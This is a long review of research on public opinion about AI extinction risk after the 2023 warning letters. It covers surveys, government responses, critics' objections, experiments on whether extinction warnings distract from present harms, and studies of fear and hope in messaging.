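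Survey respondents' beliefs about extinction depended heavily on the question. YouGov set no time limit, and 44% called AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss specified a period, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. In June the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates raised the average. Half of respondents said 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%.

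Most of the 59% who agreed with the extinction statement thought the danger fairly unlikely and seldom worried about it. Agreeing with a statement commits a respondent to nothing, and Rethink Priorities cautioned that agreement might not carry over to specific policies. In its April report, it also doubted that more extreme positions would have mass appeal, but said public communication might change that.

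### Why a quarter disagreed

To find out why some people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the results. The most common reason, given in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more. Respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction in 23.4% of comments, and said AI was not a threat yet in 21.6%. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Fewer than one in ten argued that people would always control AI, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

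Many who named other priorities objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. CAIS had chosen those comparisons to convey the scale of the danger, but they seem to have made the claim easier for some readers to reject. These comments do not amount to opposition to safety policy, since a person who thinks AI less urgent than nuclear war may still want strict rules for it. Others named climate change, and respondents younger than the median were much more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%). This looks like the competition for concern that the distraction hypothesis predicts, but it shows only how people ranked the problems. The experiments in the next section test whether a warning changes that ranking. The sample was small and unweighted, and stated reasons can be rationalisations of a gut reaction.

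### Do frightened people want stricter rules?

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who see more risk in AI also support slowing it down, as a campaigner might hope. They used responses from 1,099 American adults to the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), conducted between May and July 2023. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements measured perceived risk: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Three measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and three measured support for bans on AGI smarter than humans, data centres big enough to train it, and sentient AI.

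Perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI and for bans better than any other factor in the analysis, including age, sex, politics and trust in government or AI companies. After adjusting for those factors, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. In the survey's own units, someone who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk tended to score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about one point higher on support for bans.

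This strong correlation does not show that warnings work, because nobody in the study received one. People who already dislike technology companies may both see more risk and want more rules, in which case raising their estimate of the risk would not change their support for rules. Some may have first decided that they want AI stopped and then agreed with statements that fit that view. Even if perceived risk does cause support, a warning has to raise perceived risk first, and the polls on daily worry suggest that this was not easy. Bullock and colleagues say that they could not test causation and call for experiments.

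Belief in extinction also appears to matter less to policy support than campaigners might expect. On average, respondents leaned slightly against the statement that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.86, where 4 is neutral) but towards banning AGI smarter than humans (4.66), so many of them apparently favoured a ban without believing extinction was likely. They agreed most strongly that AI may harm future generations (5.07).

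### What governments did

By September the Future of Life Institute could point to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the pause letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT, which had given officials their own reasons to act. Italy's data-protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT two days after the letter appeared, citing privacy and the protection of children.

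On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, let outsiders help test them, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises were voluntary, and none of the companies agreed to slow down. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

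American officials gave several reasons for acting, and the letters do not stand out among them. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had added to his worries. At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman did not bring up extinction in his reply.

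European politicians acknowledged the letters more openly. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two in charge of the AI Act, published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message that AI needed serious political attention, and asked for a world summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. However, the Commission had drafted the AI Act in 2021, so the letters could at most have helped to strengthen it.

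The strongest evidence that the extinction statement helped comes from Britain. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read it out in a speech and warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. A week later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised there that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

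But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in mid-March, before any of the three warnings, and funded with £100 million in April. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before they signed the public statement, and the joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. Private persuasion may therefore deserve as much credit as the public warning. In the speech where he quoted the statement, Sunak also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

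Hinton's resignation is a rival explanation to the letters, but it was also a widely reported public warning, so any influence it had counts in favour of speaking out. ChatGPT would almost certainly have drawn governments' attention to AI in 2023 without any warnings. Judging by the speeches, though, I think governments would have been less likely to discuss extinction. The letters and the scientists behind them seem to have changed what heads of government were willing to say and given a new institution a focus on safety. They did not produce a law limiting how powerful an AI system anyone could build.

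### The critics

The first prominent attack on the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. FLI had listed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter two days after it appeared. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms were already happening, that people and companies caused them, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and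 exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, which any enforceable pause would have had to define.

The laws and orders that followed also addressed present harms. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and the AI Act, as Bullock and colleagues note, restricts facial recognition and live biometric surveillance. The critics had a stronger case about the Bletchley summit. Shortly before it, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The organisers had chosen to concentrate on the most advanced models,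 and space at the two-day meeting was limited.

Other critics thought the signers wanted to hold back their competitors. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, written in March, argued that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while companies that employed many of the signers caught up. Musk's involvement made this easy to believe. His foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, and he had registered a new AI company, xAI, weeks before the letter came out. He announced it in July, during the six months for which he had asked others to pause. But nobody gained time, because there was no pause, and Bengio had no rival model to protect.

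After the extinction statement, LeCun and Andrew Ng now accused the leading companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups and free, open models. Altman had given them some grounds in May, when he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But OpenAI lobbied in Europe for lighter treatment under the AI Act, and Congress never created the licensing agency. This does not clear the executives' motives, since a company can praise regulation in general and still resist specific rules for selfish reasons. However, the extinction statement did not deliver the protected market that critics predicted.

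The suspicion that companies were using the fear of extinction for their own gain could still have done harm by turning the public against the warning. There is a little evidence that it had not spread far by mid-2023. Rethink Priorities listed themes from the comments of the 342 people who disagreed with the statement, and this suspicion was not among them. But respondents were reacting to the statement's text, and many may not have known who had signed it.

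## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics of the 2023 letters believed the distraction hypothesis, which can be a claim about individuals or about institutions. The first claim is that people who read about extinction then worry less about biased software, misinformation or lost jobs. The second is that newspapers, funders and legislatures give those harms less space, money and time than they would have if nobody had warned about extinction.

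Critics have mostly made the institutional claim or conflated the two claims. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. It argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, worried in 2023 about where money and "legislative attention" were going. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complains that people focused on AGI and the far future "receive outsized resources". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must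 not distract policymakers. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* attributes the distraction argument to both Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the technology companies, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta.

Attention is finite, but stories about extinction might displace either stories about AI bias or stories about unrelated subjects such as football. They might also make people more interested in everything that can go wrong with AI.

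### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three survey experiments on a total of 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

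Each experiment had four groups. One group read the headlines and first few lines of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' items would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

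Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The questions changed between studies.

| Study (2024) | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 February) | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause each outcome, from 1 to 5 |
| 2 (21 May) | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | The likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened, from 1 to 10 |
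| 3 (13 June) | 4,800 in the US | Capability on both scales, and likelihood and impact from 1 to 10 |

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Because this wording mixes up what AI could do with what it will do, they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2. In Study 3, they put all three questions to a larger sample. Each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type in the first two studies and all of the statements in Study 3.

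The article reports p-values for the effects of the headlines, without intervals. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and it is enough to work out a rough interval. In Study 3, for example, the existential headlines raised the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.45. That p-value corresponds to an effect of about 0.755 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146, and the 95% interval is

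0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to 0.40.

The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, with intervals calculated in this way. A p-value printed as 0.00 in the article could be anything below 0.005, so "within" marks the widest interval that fits. The last column gives Hoes and Gilardi's p-values adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three studies.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect in points | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p |
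|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | within 0.08 to 0.48 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | within 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | within 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
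| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | within −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the table's seven rows on immediate harm shows the fall in ratings that the distraction hypothesis predicts. In Study 1, people who had read about existential risk also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps reading about one danger makes AI look more dangerous in general.

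The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, so the evidence is not much weaker than for a result just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Biased hiring software may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but that should have lowered the rating in Study 3 too. There the rating rose slightly, and the interval excludes a drop as large as 0.42. I would trust Study 3 more because it had a bigger sample and more ratings from each person. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

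Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. Reading the headlines about existential risk did not reverse either ranking. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, even though existential harms could include human extinction, so the impact question may have measured something vaguer than the amount of damage.

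### What the experiments rule out

Judging by the intervals from Study 3, reading a few headlines about existential risk is unlikely to lower the average reader's rating of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. This is good evidence against the claim that a single warning makes people care less about bias, misinformation or job losses.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, says the distraction claim is simply untrue. The post also points out that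 Hoes announced the paper with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against a finding that reassures people who warn about extinction.

Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, but people who follow the news have seen such stories for years, so the experiments don't measure the effects of repetition. The three ratings also let participants score every danger highly, whereas someone with one evening to volunteer or one letter to write to a senator has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

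The effects in the table also come from comparing reading about extinction with reading nothing. But an editor may drop a story about biased policing software to make room for one about extinction, and readers then miss what the dropped story would have taught them. For that reason *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, and leaves open the effects on funding, regulators and the choice of what to discuss. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

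### Whether extinction crowds out other news

Existential risk appears in a small share of news articles about AI's harms and risks, which suggests that extinction has not taken over the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.2% of them. Risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 32.9%. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

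These percentages are rough. The language model GPT-4o sorted the items, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 that researchers had also labelled by hand in plainly wrong categories. Paywalls also kept many newspapers out of the sample. But errors of that size could hardly hide heavy coverage of extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used the same news database and language model to sort articles from six countries by a different list of risks. Failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that covers ordinary malfunctions as well as AI with dangerous aims, appeared in at most 21% of any country's articles. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37%.

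An average over almost three years could hide a few months in which extinction dominated coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 that found many were sensational and focused on warnings. A small share of coverage alone also can't show whether extinction stories displaced others, because we don't know what editors would have printed instead. A more informative test would be whether articles about present harms declined as articles about extinction increased.

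Evidence from Sweden suggests that extinction warnings did not distract from present harms. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They judged that 31 were mainly about concrete, short-term risks and 11 about long-term or existential ones, while 32 did not make risk a central argument. Both kinds of warning became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but pieces on short-term risks increased more. Extinction warnings may even have provoked some of those pieces. In February 2023 Moa Johansson, who also co-wrote the study, co-wrote a newspaper article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (a colleague classified it for the study). The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covers only 74 articles from one country and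 ChatGPT was driving interest in AI as a whole.

Industry news may take more attention away from AI's present harms than extinction warnings do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research on the British press in 2018, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements.

### Money and legislation

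Funding for groups working on present harms did not collapse after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023. It also raised its support for the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so any shift in their priorities might have come later. The groups might also have received more if nobody had talked about extinction. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is about shares, so it could be right even if every group's budget grew.

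For legislatures, the best evidence comes from American states, many of which have set up committees to study AI and advise on laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports that 18 of these committees had published. Eleven reports (61%) discussed discrimination or toxic content. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Because the reports don't mention extinction, it is very unlikely to have crowded out other topics in them. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, so hopes of prosperity seem to compete more strongly for legislators' attention than extinction does.

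The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents, most of them from the US federal government, on how well they covered different risks. Security flaws, privacy and transparency were among the best-covered subjects. Environmental harm, the concentration of power and the devaluing of human work were among the worst covered, which fits the critics' view that governments neglect these problems. But the subjects that were covered better were mostly established regulatory concerns rather than extinction. The ranking is approximate because the model tended to overrate the documents' coverage.

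Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, argue that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating present harms. But their paper reviews the assumptions behind such fears and doesn't measure how legislators used their time. The clearest case of displacement is the 2023 Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government explained beforehand that it thought other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and job losses. That choice left less time on the agenda for the critics' concerns. To show that it also affected legislation, critics would need to identify a measure on present harms that a government dropped or delayed because it was busy with extinction risk.

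## Experiments comparing fear with hope

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat they face. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health subjects such as smoking, cancer and unsafe sex, and practitioners still disagree about them. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which campaigns against drug abuse, thinks they don't work. A warning that AGI could cause human extinction is a fear appeal about a much larger threat, so this research gives some idea of how people will react to one.

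### When fear leads to denial

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the "extended parallel process model" in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why some frightening messages persuade people while others fail or backfire. In this model, people judge a warning twice (Witte, 1995, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*).

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work ("response efficacy") and whether they could carry it out ("self-efficacy").

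People who think they can avert the threat try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer, for example, starts wearing sunscreen. People who think they can't avert it try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or resent the speaker for trying to manipulate them. Witte's "critical point" is where the threat starts to outweigh the hope of averting it. A message can therefore become less persuasive as it becomes more frightening, unless it also convinces people that they can do something. If it doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on what they already believe.

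Witte gives two examples of how warnings can fail for different reasons. In 1988 American officials advised most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but people did not feel threatened, so few responded. People who live beside a nuclear reactor may feel very threatened and think they can do little about it. Under Witte's model, they would deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor or protest angrily. Witte classes the protest as a way of coping with fear rather than with danger, though many AI campaigners would count it as a success.

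### How well fear appeals work

The largest test of such theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. In each sample, one group saw a frightening message and the other saw a less frightening one or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

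They report the effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.29. If answers follow a bell curve, the probability that a random person from the frightened group is more persuaded than a random person from the other group is

Φ(0.29 / √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A message with no effect would give 0.50, so fear appeals usually help, but not by much.

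| Type of message | *d* | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

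Fear appeals that reassured people about the remedy had about twice the effect of those that did not. Even without reassurance, fear appeals persuaded people on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which such appeals reliably backfired. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no clear difference (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

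The effects vary a lot around these averages. In one of the pooled studies, by Wong and Cappella, a threatening message had almost no effect when it gave people little confidence in the remedy (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when it gave them more (0.81). The comparisons in the table are also weaker evidence than the experiments behind them, because messages with and without reassurance may have differed in other ways.

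Sceptics can cite *Threatening communication*, a stricter 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which Witte co-wrote, found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. The 2013 result need not contradict the larger meta-analysis, since most samples in the larger one measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

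### What this predicts for an extinction message

Suppose readers are told only that AI could kill everyone. Those who find this far-fetched will stop at the first judgement, as most people did with radon, and telling them what to do won't help. Those who believe it will ask what they can do. Since they haven't been told, and few have ever helped to stop a technology, many will conclude that they can do nothing. According to Witte's model, those readers will avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent the messenger.

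The meta-analysis suggests a milder outcome, in which the message still persuades, but less than it could. However, most fear appeals studied recommend an action, even when they don't reassure people that it works, so a warning that recommends nothing could do worse than the 0.21 in the table. Both the model and the meta-analysis imply that campaigners would gain more from adding a believable remedy than from describing extinction more vividly.

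The warnings of 2023 did not do this well. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk implied that the risk could be reduced, but gave readers nothing to do. In TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a remedy but told readers not to expect it to be adopted.

A survey may not reveal that people feel helpless. When a pollster asks whether the government should regulate AI, the question already includes a remedy, and saying yes takes no effort. A respondent could therefore support regulation and still feel helpless afterwards.

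### A frightening article and a hopeful one

An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford came close to testing these predictions. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and warned that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they escaped control. The fearful version dealt only with the risks. The hopeful version drew attention to promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

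Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, the share choosing 1 was a third of the share in the group that read nothing, and the share choosing 7 rose from 2% to 9%. This suggests that fear did not drive many readers into denial, since denial should have led more of them to choose 1. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

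All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily have been due to chance. The hopeful article may still have had a real advantage that the experiment missed. With about 300 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is √(2/300) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations, so the experiment had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 0.43 and 0.21 in the meta-analysis.

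The answers fit Witte's account. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and people who thought so supported it more. Readers who felt afraid also supported regulation more. The hopeful article's apparent lead therefore seems to come from confidence in regulation rather than from a cheerful mood. However, the student randomly assigned only the articles, not the feelings or beliefs that followed, so people who already wanted regulation may have been more likely to call it effective.

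The student also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development. The fearful article had the strongest effect on this question, and people who felt more hopeful were less willing to support a pause. This makes sense, because readers who have just learned that safety work is going well have less reason to stop development. A hopeful warning might therefore work best in a campaign for a licensing agency, and a frightening one in a campaign for a halt.

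People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than those who read nothing to say they would look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The student did not check whether they later did either.

The student called the work "highly imperfect" because it was a first study that tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so a better example or a clumsy paragraph in one of them could explain some of the differences. I would treat the finding about the pause as a good hypothesis to test in a larger experiment with several articles for each tone.

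Professional communicators have given similar advice about other harms from AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the underlying research, which used interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people. That research supports the general idea of offering a remedy, but it concerned AI's effects on society and didn't test messages about extinction.

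### Before-and-after studies by campaigners

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, tested real news items instead of specially written articles. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in December 2022 and divided them among ten articles and videos. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, then estimated it again. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

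The study had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after watching a video about AI killing people, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They were recruited through Prolific, whose members are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

Georgiadis also calculated how many people became more aware of the risk, but counted anyone whose estimate fell as showing "no effect". This would hide any boomerang effect among a minority. The average does include the falls, so the rises outweighed them.

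In April 2023 the Observatory ran a similar study with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points after every item, and rose most after Yudkowsky's TIME article, which had drawn laughter at the White House. Concern, which participants rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points after his article and by 1.5 after items from CNN and The Economist. Fox News items raised concern least, and participants trusted Fox less than the other outlets. But only 50 people saw each item, and the items differed in content as well as source, so the ranking isn't reliable. The rise after Yudkowsky's article is still some evidence that ordinary readers don't automatically dismiss an extreme warning.

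Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, ran an even simpler test on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. In *Effective AI Outreach*, he reports that 79% became more concerned after reading a short text about catastrophic risk and 2% became less concerned. But he measured this by asking people afterwards whether the text had changed their concern. The question offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one option for "less concerned", which suggested the answer he was looking for. His results are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect of a warning is.

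The Observatory's repeated surveys are better for tracking awareness over time. The Observatory asks Americans on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The share who listed AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34%, give or take about 5 points of sampling error, in a 2026 survey of 300 people, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused the latest rise. The surveys can't separate those causes from the effect of campaigns, and Prolific members may follow AI more closely than most people.

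### Hope about the technology itself

"Hope" can also mean optimism about the benefits of AI rather than about controlling it. Technology companies spread this kind of hope when they promise cures and prosperity, and it could work against safety rules.

Researchers at Georgia State University compared hopeful and gloomy messages about AI in May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, education and public safety. Another read a gloomy article on the same subjects, which covered errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance rather than extinction. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

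Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Their optimistic texts described how AI could save energy, and their pessimistic texts described how much energy it uses. The table compares each kind of text with no text. The intervals for this experiment are calculated from its p-values.

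| Outcome | After an optimistic text | After a pessimistic text |
|---|---|---|
| **Georgia State, 1 to 7** | | |
| AI's future effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| **Brodeur and colleagues, −100 to 100** | | |
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (−9.8 to 1.4) | +5.4 (−0.1 to 11.0) |

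In both experiments, the pessimistic text changed beliefs more than the optimistic one. It also changed beliefs about topics it didn't discuss. People who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Similarly, in the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines could make AI seem more capable of causing other harms.

Support for regulation changed much less than beliefs did. Brodeur and colleagues report in their summary that optimistic messages lowered support, but their main estimate is compatible with no effect. Only the version attributed to a journalist had a statistically significant effect, in a test that looked for a change in just one direction. Even if the estimated drop is accurate, average support would still be about 37 on a scale where 0 is neutral. The Georgia State experiment found no drop. These experiments therefore provide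 little evidence that a few optimistic articles turn Americans against regulating AI, though years of advertising might have a larger effect.

The increase in support after the pessimistic texts is slightly better established, because it appeared in both experiments. However, the Georgia State result is flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. This left the article groups with a higher share of patient people, who may view regulation differently.

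The gloomy Georgia State article also made people less confident that science can solve problems without creating new ones. This doesn't necessarily hurt a movement that relies on scientists' warnings. The question was about the consequences of science rather than scientists' honesty, and a person can distrust new technology while believing the scientists who warn about it.

Short messages seem to do less. In a 2021 experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, one group read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read neither that sentence nor a positive one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

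### Effects after weeks, and on behaviour

In all these AI experiments, participants gave their final answers in the same sitting in which they received the message. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not contact its own participants again.

Research on other subjects offers a rough guide to whether the effects of a message last. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, effects were on average no smaller in the 27 samples whose participants answered more than two weeks after the message than in those whose participants answered the same day. This is encouraging, but different people took part in the immediate and delayed studies, so the comparison doesn't show how long an effect lasts in one person.

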